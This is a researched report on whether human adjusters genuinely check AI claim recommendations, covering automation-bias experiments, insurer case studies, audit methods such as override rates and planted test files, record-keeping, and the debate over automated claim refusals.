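These results are partly evidence that reviewers do not simply rubber-stamp recommendations. A reviewer who accepted every recommendation would score exactly the same as the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. To score lower than the AI alone, the people working with it must have used their own judgement to reject some of its correct answers.

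### Checking court files with an AI assistant

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studies a task that closely resembles checking a claim file. If a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default after checking that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

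Reviewers miss errors. In an audit of 188 debt cases in which the court had granted default judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

The researchers then built an assistant using a language model, GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it works as follows:

1. It retrieves the pages of the file most likely to matter.
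2. The model picks out the quotes and tables needed to decide the point.
3. Ordinary code looks for those passages in the original file and discards any that it can't find.
4. The model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives a short explanation that cites the surviving passages.

The reviewer can open the cited page with the passage highlighted and check the recommendation in seconds. The model may still have misread the passage or missed other relevant ones.

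Sixty-six law students in the experiment received 80 minutes of training and were then randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, which produced 204 reviews in each group. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

The gains were largest where the answer was buried in the documents. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, 48% fewer in checking the debtor's address, and 47% fewer in checking the date of the last payment. This table shows how the two groups handled sound and defective cases:

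| Type of defect | Defective reviews | Defects caught, unaided | Defects caught, with assistant | Sound cases passed, unaided | Sound cases passed, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Needs correcting first | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students working unaided were suspicious and rejected many files that had no defects, and the assistant helped them see that the evidence was there. With it, they also caught more defects of every type, although Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to say much about this.

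The students still missed defects with the assistant's help. Six reviews involved a gap in the record of who had owned the debt, and both groups caught only half of them. Finding such a gap takes more reasoning than looking up a date. Assisted students caught about 12 of 19 defects involving the debtor's address, while unaided students caught about 13, even though the assisted students were more accurate overall.

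Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But on nearly every requirement, assisted students accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right. These losses were much smaller than the gains from following correct advice. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is better than the average result in either analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

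Reviewers had easier conditions in the experiment than they do at the court, with more than twice the time per case and a checklist. They also used the assistant for only one session, and people may become more trusting after months of good advice. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court to test this. The results may also slightly favour the assistant, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, and the unaided students, who were slower, were presumably more likely to run out of time.

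For insurers, this is the best available evidence that a person can work quickly with AI and still check its output. It applies most directly to facts in the file, such as the date on a plumber's invoice or the wording of an exclusion. It applies less well to the kitchen leak, because a citation to a photograph of stained wood doesn't show when the wood got wet, and the adjuster has to phone someone to find out.

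### An insurer's alert in Chile

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts* (Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study to a real claims department. It examines a Chilean workers' compensation insurer that covers about 2.6 million people. The insurer's doctors decide whether work caused the injury, and therefore whether the insurer pays, which is a coverage decision rather than a medical one.

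In November 2019, the insurer added a pop-up warning in 25 of 82 clinics, chosen at random. When a doctor entered certain diagnoses, the warning said that, based on past decisions, the diagnosis had a high probability of being ineligible for coverage. It contained no information about the particular patient. A home insurer could similarly tell adjusters that most rotten cabinets turn out to be old damage.

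Doctors had been approving about 35% of the claims in the main sample. The alert cut approvals by 3.9 percentage points, mostly for diagnoses where the right answer was uncertain. A committee at each clinic reviewed the doctors' decisions daily. The share it reversed had been about 3%, and it fell by between one and two percentage points, depending on which of the paper's calculations is used. The researchers conclude that the alert improved the doctors' decisions.

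That conclusion is doubtful from the patients' side. The committee mainly reversed approvals and overturned refusals in only 0.3% of visits, so it would rarely have caught a valid claim that a doctor had refused. Approvals also fell by at least about twice as much as the reversals alone would explain, so the committee would probably have left at least about half of the lost approvals in place. Some of those may still have been invalid, because the committee stopped reviewing when its allotted time ran out.

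The researchers also tested why doctors changed their minds. The alert had more effect on doctors who had been at the insurer longer and on those who had previously approved the most claims. If it had worked by informing doctors, it should have most affected newcomers, who knew least about past decisions. Alé-Chilet and colleagues suggest that the message changed how doctors felt about approving a claim, perhaps by making it seem riskier to go against the alert. If so, doctors at an actual insurer felt exposed when they disagreed, without a manager needing to threaten them.

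One of the researchers worked for the insurer until 2021, and the insurer supplied the data. The paper also includes findings that are awkward for the insurer, which makes the study more credible.

### Does experience protect an adjuster?

Experience usually helps reviewers resist wrong recommendations. Very experienced radiologists got 45.5% of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong, more than twice the rate of inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation using written breast-imaging cases, found that the odds of automation bias among doctors with more training were about a tenth of those among doctors with less. The simulation involved only 20 trainee doctors, so the true difference could be much smaller.

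The participants' motivation also matters. Many experiments pay online workers small sums for tasks they have no stake in, such as guessing whether a stranger will reoffend. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. When such experts did show the bias in other studies, the evidence for it was much weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

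An experienced adjuster who knows water damage would therefore probably resist a wrong finding of seepage better than a student or an online worker. But a trainee approving recommended refusals may be more like the inexperienced radiologists than like an expert. The Chilean result also gives reason not to rely on years of service. Most doctors there were in their thirties and more than half left each year, so even the longer-serving ones were hardly veterans. But they had decided more of the insurer's cases than their newer colleagues, and the alert influenced them more.

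Experiments may also make professionals look more careful than they are at work. A pathologist in a trial knows that researchers are checking the answers, but an adjuster with 20 files left on a Friday afternoon may reasonably assume that nobody will check.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Asking the adjuster to form a view before seeing the recommendation should reduce anchoring, and a separate view protected the claimant in *Kosierowski v. Allstate*. The experimental support is less clear. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Doctors in both arrangements made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. But average accuracy doesn't show how many doctors abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong AI one, which would be the better test of independence.

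Showing the system's confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Showing a range of dollar values might work differently, since the adjuster has to choose a figure. But the range could also anchor the adjuster to values inside it, which is a particular problem if the insurer has set the whole range too low.

The evidence on whether a system's explanations help people is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people improved more with AI when it provided explanations. Neither result shows that explanations help people reject bad advice. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented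 to them, even though the explanations contained errors.

Giving reviewers evidence they can check seems to work better than giving them an account of the model's reasoning. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations increased over-reliance and that checkable evidence could reduce it. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries, which claims departments have bought in large numbers, improved neither speed nor quality on their own.

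Requiring adjusters to write down their own reasons has less direct support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the things that affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts, so having to justify a decision may make people check more carefully. But someone who has already accepted the recommendation can easily write a reason that matches it, or ask the software for one. A checklist of specific questions may be harder to answer without reading the file. The unaided law students had a checklist and rejected more defective cases than the court did, though they also had more time.

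General training about AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias. This is probably the trial of physicians trained in AI literacy that *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) cites. Showing adjusters examples of the mistakes their own software makes might work better, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system.

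More time helps at least a little. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* discusses an experiment that gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds to make a prediction, and reversed the AI's advice in some trials. Workers with 25 seconds were more likely to depart from the reversed advice. Collins, who wrote the paper, questions whether following the advice should be called anchoring, and it may be sensible to follow a usually reliable adviser when there are only ten seconds to decide. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent. The errors made under time pressure seemed worse, though there were few of them. An insurer can't work out from these findings how many minutes an adjuster needs to review a water claim.

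### When is independent review more likely?

How well people decide with an AI's help depends a great deal on whether they are better at the task than the AI. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The experiment on fake hotel reviews also asked people to classify bird photographs, and the AI was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to ignore advice about it.

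Reviewers also defer more when a recommendation is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An adjuster can easily check the price of a cabinet door against a supplier's list, but needs evidence from outside the file to check the age of a stain. The adjuster is therefore least likely to challenge the software's finding on the stain's age, which decides the kitchen claim.

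Dividing the work differently may help with this. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their results were promising but not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, though other features of those experiments might explain this. For the kitchen leak, the software could price the repairs and find the exclusion but leave the date of the leak blank. The adjuster would then have no finding of seepage to approve, and would have to ask the homeowner or the plumber when the pipe began to leak.

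## How can genuine review be told from nominal review?

Courts, examiners and insurers can't observe an adjuster's judgement directly, so they have to infer it from records such as a time in a log, a note or a changed figure. Schwarcz calls meaningful review "a quality of cognition, not of procedure" and warns that every proxy for it is imperfect. He still expects courts to recognise the worst systems, in which reviewers lack the time, information, authority or incentive to disagree. The usual proxies are much more reliable for detecting that no review took place than for confirming that a review was adequate.

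### Time on the file and documents opened

A very short review can show that judgement was impossible. Nobody can read a medical record in the 1.2 seconds that the Cigna plaintiffs allege. A long review is weaker evidence of genuine judgement, because a log usually records how long a file stayed on the screen, and the adjuster may have been away from the desk. The log also omits work done away from the screen, such as inspecting the claimant's kitchen the day before.

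To interpret review times, an insurer needs to know how long a proper review takes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI in software development, says the time available should exceed what a competent reviewer needs, and suggests monitoring review times and the length of the queue. A claims manager could time experienced adjusters as they decide 30 water damage claims without an AI recommendation. If each claim took 10 to 25 minutes, a 40-second approval by an adjuster who had not already worked on the claim would need explaining.

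Setting a minimum review time is less useful. Schwarcz expects it to produce "clock-watching", with adjusters waiting until they can click. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people searched images for targets. Making them wait before answering didn't stop them from missing targets more often when the targets were rare.

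The list of documents an adjuster opened is often more informative than the time spent, because it can be compared with the disputed fact. If the evidence that the rot is old depends on six photographs and the adjuster opened none of them, the adjuster probably didn't judge its age independently, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as copies of the photographs in the summary. But opening all six shows only that they were displayed, and an adjuster who knows that managers count clicks can open every attachment in ten seconds.

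The order in which an adjuster opened the documents helps a little to show whether the review was genuine. An adjuster who read the plumber's invoice before the AI's recommendation had a chance to form an independent view.

### Written reasons

A note is good evidence of judgement when it contains something the adjuster could have learned only by investigating. It is hard to write "Plumber says the pipe split that morning, but the cabinet backs were already soft" without speaking to the plumber, whereas an adjuster could copy "Damage consistent with long-term seepage" from the AI's recommendation.

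Software can now write the first kind of note too, if the plumber's statement is in the file. The insurer should record whether the adjuster typed the note, edited a draft or accepted one unchanged. Mistakes can also show where a note came from. If the AI summary gives the wrong date for the plumber's visit and the adjuster's note repeats it, the adjuster probably relied on the summary rather than the invoice.

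*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's answer, which leaves evidence that an ordinary note can't. If an adjuster first writes $20,000, then sees the recommended $9,400 and approves it, the file shows a change of $10,600 that needs a reason. There may be a good one, such as an exclusion the adjuster had forgotten. An insurer could compare first and final figures across hundreds of claims to see how far its adjusters move towards the software's recommendations. Adjusters could defeat this by entering careless first figures, so somebody would have to review a sample of first figures too.

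### Complaints and appeals

An insurer's reviews aren't necessarily genuine just because few people challenge its refusals, or because it often wins when they do. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. The homeowner with the kitchen leak, for example, might worry about the renewal of her policy.

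The Humana lawsuit showed why the reversal rate on appeal isn't an error rate, and federal health data suggest how far the two can differ. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least in part.

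*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed them. The refusals came from 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019. Expert reviewers estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure and the appeals figure come from different years, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an estimate of the error rate based on appeals would probably have been far off.

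Reversal rates also vary between markets. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for privately managed Medicaid plans (for people on low incomes) and 43% for plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. The people who appeal, and the evidence they add, may differ between markets, so the lower marketplace rate isn't enough to show that those insurers review most carefully.

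### What an override rate can hide

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It is cheap to calculate, and examiners using the NAIC's draft questionnaire may ask for it. But it mixes good corrections with bad ones. It depends on three quantities:

- *e*, the error rate, is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects.
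- *f*, the false-override rate, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer changes.

The override rate is then:

**override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f**

If 50 of 1,000 recommended denials are wrong, *e* is 0.05. A careful reviewer who overrides 80% of the wrong denials and none of the correct ones has an override rate of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0, which is 4%. Another reviewer reads nothing and overrides 4% of the denials at random. That reviewer's *c* and *f* are both 0.04, so the override rate is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.04, which is also 4%.

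| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Denials overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong denials corrected | 40 | 2 |
| Correct denials reversed | 0 | 38 |
| Wrong denials left standing | 10 | 48 |

Some adjusters' overrides are close to random, in that they have little to do with which recommendations are wrong. An adjuster might pay whenever a claimant sounds angry, or reject a few recommendations each week to meet a manager's target.

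A low override rate is more informative if the insurer knows the error rate. Every correction is an override, so the share of errors that adjusters catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If 5% of denials are wrong and adjusters override 0.5% of denials, they catch at most one wrong denial in ten. If they override 4% at the same error rate, they could be catching anywhere from none to 80% of the wrong denials.

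*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That is too strong for small numbers of recommendations. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, an adjuster who sees 100 of them has about a 37% chance of seeing no wrong ones. After several thousand recommendations, having seen no wrong ones is no longer a plausible explanation for never overriding.

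Cutting the kitchen payment from $9,400 to $9,370 over the price of paint also counts as the same single override as raising it to $23,000. Even a large change can leave the decision wrong if the adjuster has anchored on the software's figure. An insurer should therefore record the size and direction of each change, and count an error as caught only if the final decision is right.

### A second review of a random sample

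The simplest way to tell the two reviewers apart is to have someone competent decide some of their claims again. Each reviewer left 960 denials standing. The careful reviewer was wrong on 10 of them and the random reviewer on 48, so a random sample of 200 from each would contain about two wrong denials for the careful reviewer and about ten for the random one. Rereading 20 of each reviewer's overrides would take less work and show a larger difference, because all 20 of the careful reviewer's would be right, compared with about one of the random reviewer's. But that check can't be used on an adjuster who never overrides anything.

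American unemployment insurance has used this method for years. Each state draws a random sample of denied claims every week, for a total of 450 claims a year (U.S. Department of Labor, *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26*, 2025). Independent investigators audit them, using the existing file and new interviews, according to O'Rourke's *Workers Denied* (2025), written for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. The interviews matter because an investigator who only rereads the file has no more facts than the first reviewer had, so someone auditing the kitchen leak claim would have to phone the plumber.

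O'Rourke reports that 9% to 19% of denials over ten years were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits. The program counts procedural errors separately. In California in 2023, more than 97% of denials based on past earnings contained an error, but only about 26% were improper. In most of the denials with errors, the agency had mishandled a required check of more recent earnings, and the worker didn't qualify anyway. Insurers should also count improper denials and procedural errors separately, because in most states a homeowner can't win a bad faith case over a poor investigation that reached the right answer.

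A sample large enough to judge a department can be too small to judge one adjuster. In the Department of Labor's specimen report, 128 re-examined denials give an improper denial rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 6% or 17%.

The unemployment investigators know that they are looking at denials, so their review is independent but not blind. An insurer could go further by mixing paid and refused claims and hiding both the software's recommendation and the first adjuster's decision. A second reviewer who sees either one may anchor on the same $9,400. The sample should also cover refusals at least as thoroughly as payments, unlike the daily reviews at the Chilean insurer.

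Experienced adjusters will sometimes disagree about how old a stain is. Some of the disputed decisions will be "fairly debatable", in the language of bad faith law, and an insurer may be tempted to leave them out of the results. Doing so can inflate measured accuracy, as Yorke (2026) shows in *Beyond accuracy*. She had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable setups, and compared the answers with those of human coders. When she kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed.

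Her results are also a reason not to use another run of the model as the second reviewer. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Two runs of a seepage model could agree about the cabinets because both misread stained wood in the same way.

### Planted errors

A random sample is a slow way to measure a catch rate, because most of the recommendations in it are correct. To find the 50 wrong denials in the example, the insurer would have to re-examine all 1,000. Planting 50 errors would be much faster.

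To plant an error, the insurer's quality staff build a realistic claim file for a fictitious claimant and attach a recommendation they know is wrong. They might copy a closed claim for a kitchen leak, change the names, include an invoice showing that the pipe had just split, and recommend refusing to pay for the cabinets because the damage is old. The file then joins an adjuster's normal queue. Whatever the adjuster decides, the system stops the letter and the payment.

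With 50 planted errors, the careful reviewer would find about 40, and 40 catches would give a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89% for the true catch rate. The random reviewer would find about two, and two catches would give an interval of about 1% to 13%. With ten planted errors, eight catches would give an interval of 49% to 94%, which is narrow enough to rule out rubber-stamping but too wide to rank good adjusters.

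Giving each adjuster in a team of 20 their own 50 test files means 1,000 files, or 250 hours of work at 15 minutes each. An insurer that only wants to know whether the team as a whole catches errors could divide 50 files among the adjusters instead.

The method can also show why adjusters miss errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also testing reviewers without the software. An adjuster who spots 45 of 50 fresh leaks unaided, but only 30 when the software recommends classifying them as seepage, relies on it too much. One who spots 30 either way needs to learn more about water damage.

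There seems to be no published account of a home or motor insurer testing its adjusters with planted errors, but airports do something similar every day. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to images of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that security officers at one European airport caught 88% of these pictures. At many airports under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

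The planted pictures don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of them, and estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of pictures projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Officers who learn to recognise the fakes can score well without getting any better at finding real weapons. Planted claim files can also be recognisable as fakes. If an adjuster rings the plumber listed in a planted file and nobody answers, the test penalises the adjuster for investigating, so quality staff need to answer calls to that number.

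The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory in Texas, takes elaborate steps to disguise its tests as real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes mock cases in six sections of the laboratory, including toxicology and fingerprints. For the firearms section, staff from a separate quality division fire the bullets, sometimes mark them with ultraviolet ink to trace them later, and package them as the police would. They also keep the mock evidence out of a national ballistics database. An insurer would similarly have to keep test claims out of any database it shares with other companies.

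The laboratory aims for mock cases to equal about 5% of the firearms section's monthly output. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report 51 mock cases between December 2015 and June 2021, in which examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match. Examiners aren't told which cases are mock, because people who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

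About 40% of the laboratory's comparisons ended as "inconclusive" even though the quality division knew the right answer. The laboratory accepts this result when the evidence is poor. Insurers face the same scoring problem when an adjuster responds to a wrong denial planted as a test by asking for an inspection instead of rejecting it. The request should normally count as a catch because it stops the denial. But an adjuster who sends every claim for inspection would then score 100% while delaying hundreds of sound decisions, so the insurer must also measure unnecessary referrals.

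Testing also changes the behaviour it measures. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T, and the students found more of these when the researchers mixed in extra images that all contained one and gave feedback after each. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind that the researchers planted more often. Planted errors may therefore make adjusters more careful, but mostly about the kinds of error the insurer plants. If adjusters catch false findings of seepage, that is weak evidence that they notice when a summary leaves out an injury. And if the insurer plants only wrong refusals, adjusters may start approving doubtful claims to be safe.

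An insurer may hesitate to run these tests because, if it ignored a bad result, a claimant could use that result as evidence of recklessness. The result would also bear on every claim that went through the same process, and Schwarcz thinks such common evidence could make class actions easier. But an insurer that doesn't test has little to show an examiner who asks whether its human review works.

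### What the claim file should preserve

The insurer may have updated its seepage model twice by the time the homeowner's case reaches a lawyer, in which case running the current model on her photographs wouldn't show what the adjuster saw. Even an unchanged model may give different results for the same input. On 1 September 2026, Yorke ran one setup five times on the same 1,200 questions with the same instructions and settings, and 5.42% of the questions received a different topic at least once. At that rate, about 54 in every 1,000 recommendations could change without any change to the system.

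The insurer therefore needs to save the recommendation itself when the system produces it. For the kitchen leak, a useful record would contain:

- the $9,400 figure, the finding of seepage, the summary and the draft letter, exactly as the adjuster saw them
- the model's name and dated version, its instructions and settings, and any rule that sent the claim to this adjuster
- the photographs and documents the system received, including a note of any that failed to upload
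- the times at which the adjuster opened each item, and any visits or calls
- the adjuster's reasons, any edits to the draft, and any later change by a supervisor

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation and the human decision to the effects. A record of that chain would contain more than Florida's HB 527 required.

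The dated version matters because software companies often offer a model under a general name that points to whatever version is current. Yorke used such names, so she couldn't tell how much of the difference between her April and September runs came from changes to the model. She also lost the raw outputs of the April experiment when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them. An insurer could also lose its evidence if a vendor holds the only copy and the contract ends.

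The data has to stay as it was when the insurer decided, because good faith depends partly on what the insurer knew then. If a plumber's statement arrived two weeks after the refusal, a file that shows it without a date makes the adjuster look careless. If the system overwrites the first estimate whenever someone enters a new one, nobody can tell whether the adjuster changed it. In *Kosierowski*, a fuller record helped the insurer by showing that the adjuster had valued the claim independently of the program.

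### Questioning the adjuster

In an American lawsuit, the homeowner's lawyer can question the adjuster under oath before trial, in a deposition. Insurers' lawyers take this risk seriously. In *The Accountability Baseline*, Jacobs describes the "Rubber-Stamp Adjuster" as the most dangerous witness in bad faith litigation. This adjuster enters an AI valuation into the system and sends out the decision without reading the underlying file. Jacobs expects the questions to focus on the gap between the AI's recommendation and the adjuster's own judgement.

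Jacobs advises insurers to record overrides carefully, as their "best evidence of independent professional judgment". Overrides are useful evidence that an adjuster was free to disagree with the AI. But if a homeowner sues over a refusal the AI recommended, the adjuster agreed with the AI on her claim. Forty overrides on other claims wouldn't show that the adjuster considered her cabinets, and the random reviewer also had 40. The insurer needs equally careful notes of why its adjusters agreed.

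He also wants adjusters to be able to explain the software's reasoning in plain language. That would help, but it matters more that they examine the claim itself. An adjuster who phoned the plumber and felt the soft wood can justify the refusal without knowing how the model works. Being able to explain the model doesn't show that an adjuster looked at the claim.

Questions about the claim and the adjuster's other work are more revealing. What did the adjuster know before seeing the recommendation? Which fact showed that the leak was old, and what would have changed their mind? Did they try to reach the plumber? When did they last reject a finding of seepage, and how did their manager react? How many other claims did they decide that day?

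Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog for policyholders and the adjusters they hire, also suggests asking whether a program assessed the photographs, whether automated rules changed the estimate, and whether a generated summary left out important facts. The adjuster may not know, in which case the lawyer would have to question the vendor or someone who runs the system.

Memory is a serious problem with this testimony. After 18 months and several thousand claims, an honest adjuster may not remember the kitchen at all and may only be able to describe their usual practice. They may also look at the photographs while preparing to testify, notice dark staining along the base of the cabinets, and sincerely come to believe that it persuaded them at the time. But if the log shows that nobody at the insurer opened the photograph until the lawsuit began, the staining can't have been the adjuster's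 reason for refusing to pay.

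## How much human review does each kind of decision need?

Human review can catch errors and give claimants a fair hearing, but these aims call for different amounts of review. An adjuster who checks 100 correct refusals finds no errors, but 100 claimants have had a person consider their claims. Insurers, policyholders' lawyers and researchers disagree about how accurate software must be before checking it stops being worthwhile, and about whether insurers owe claimants a person's attention even then.

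### Who should decide?

Large insurers generally say that people make the decisions, with help from software. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI doesn't determine whether the company approves or denies care, and TechTarget reports similar statements from Cigna and Aetna. Allianz says the same about Project Nemo, its system for spoiled-food claims in Australia. In the company's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, Allianz executive Maria Janssen says that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional".

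A person makes every payment decision in Allianz's Project Nemo, but the company also uses "human in the loop" more loosely. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* defines it as designated people monitoring the AI and being able to correct it. The company can therefore apply the phrase to its German pet insurance, where it fully automated 49.7% of claims in 2025.

Lemonade's position on using AI to decline claims depends on what counts as AI. In 2021 the company denied using AI to "automatically decline claims", according to Fortune (2021). But Mind Matters (2021) quotes the company's explanation that AI Jim, its claims chatbot, could reject a claim "based on rules". Lemonade (2021) also said that it didn't use AI that denies claims on the basis of physical or personal features. All three statements can be true even if a program refuses a claim that nobody has looked at. According to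 Lemonade's latest annual filing, AI Jim often pays or declines claims "within seconds".

Policyholders' advocates want a person to consider every adverse decision. Property Insurance Coverage Law says a trained adjuster should look at all the facts, consider the policyholder's information, have authority to disagree with the software, and explain the result in a way the policyholder can understand. It does not object to software that pays claims faster. Its standard, like Florida's HB 527, makes no exception for small sums.

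The case for letting software decide more claims is that it may decide them better than people do. Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand (2025), in *AI-Based Claims Handling*, tested language models on exam cases for insurance clerks, on simulated claims, and on real claims that an expert claims administrator had assessed. The models were nearly perfect on simple claims and up to 94% accurate on complex ones with several parties and policies, and they often beat the human benchmarks.

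Those models are well over a year old, so current ones may do better. But exam cases normally include the facts, whereas in the kitchen claim somebody has to find out when the pipe began to leak. Even the best result on complex claims, 94%, leaves six wrong in every 100.

Insurers also expect to save money. Bain's *The $100 Billion Opportunity for Generative AI in P&C Claims Handling* estimates that generative AI could cut the cost of adjusting claims by 20% to 25%, and "leakage", which usually means paying more than necessary, by 30% to 50%. Bain, a consultancy, has an interest in such projects. Leakage also leaves out underpayment, so a model that wrongly withholds $13,600 doesn't add to it.

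### Schwarcz's argument for a fair process

Schwarcz argues that an insurer can wrong a claimant even when it correctly denies the claim. He relies on research into procedural justice, much of it by Tom Tyler, which found that people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it decides. Researchers have found this effect in courts, workplaces, schools, families and encounters with the police. People who think a process was fair are more willing to accept a result that goes against them.

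In these studies, people's sense of fairness depends on whether they could put their case and whether the decision-maker respected them, seemed neutral and seemed to have trustworthy motives. The dominant explanation now is that people care about fair procedures because the way they are treated shows them how much they matter to the group or institution. Researchers used to think people cared mainly because fair procedures produce fair results.

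Schwarcz applies this to a claimant whose claim is refused by software without real human involvement. Her dignity suffers because she has been "judged without being seen". She also loses her voice, because she can upload photographs and a statement but nobody considers them or responds. The refusal damages her trust because she bought a promise of help and the insurer responded with an automated process, often just after a fire, an injury or a theft. Secrecy makes this worse, since she can't answer reasons she doesn't know, or even tell whether a person considered her claim.

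He therefore wants courts to treat heavily automated refusals without meaningful human oversight as powerful evidence of procedural bad faith. A state could follow Washington and let the homeowner sue even if the cabinets had been rotting for months. Another could treat the missing review as initial evidence that the insurer was reckless, which the insurer would have to rebut. Under that milder rule, the homeowner would presumably still have to show that the insurer owed her money.

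Schwarcz cites *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018) as a legal parallel. In that case, a judge had sentenced a defendant using a miscalculated guideline range. The Supreme Court held that courts should ordinarily correct such mistakes, even though the judge might impose the same sentence again. The case supports Schwarcz's view that a bad process can be a harm in itself, and that a suggested number influences the person who receives it. But a software recommendation may be right, unlike the range in that case. The remedy was also a new sentencing rather than money, which suggests that a homeowner whose claim was correctly refused would be better served by a fresh review than by damages.

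### Do claimants mind when software refuses them?

There seems to be no published experiment on people whose own insurance claims were refused by software, but surveys suggest that customers dislike having AI handle claims. Claims Journal (2025) reports a J.D. Power survey in which 47% of American insurance customers were somewhat or very uncomfortable with AI processing their claims. Insurance Times reports a March 2026 KPMG survey of 2,000 British adults in which 90% thought human interaction was an important part of claims handling, and only 5% were "very confident" that AI could deliver fair settlements.

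Experiments on other decisions give Schwarcz less support. *Thumbs Up or Down* describes eleven studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them, for example after an application. People reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, but the difference was smaller for rejections. If claimants felt the same way, having a human decide would matter least for refusals, where Schwarcz thinks it matters most. But an insurance claimant believes the company already owes her the money, so a refusal may feel more like a broken promise than a failed application.

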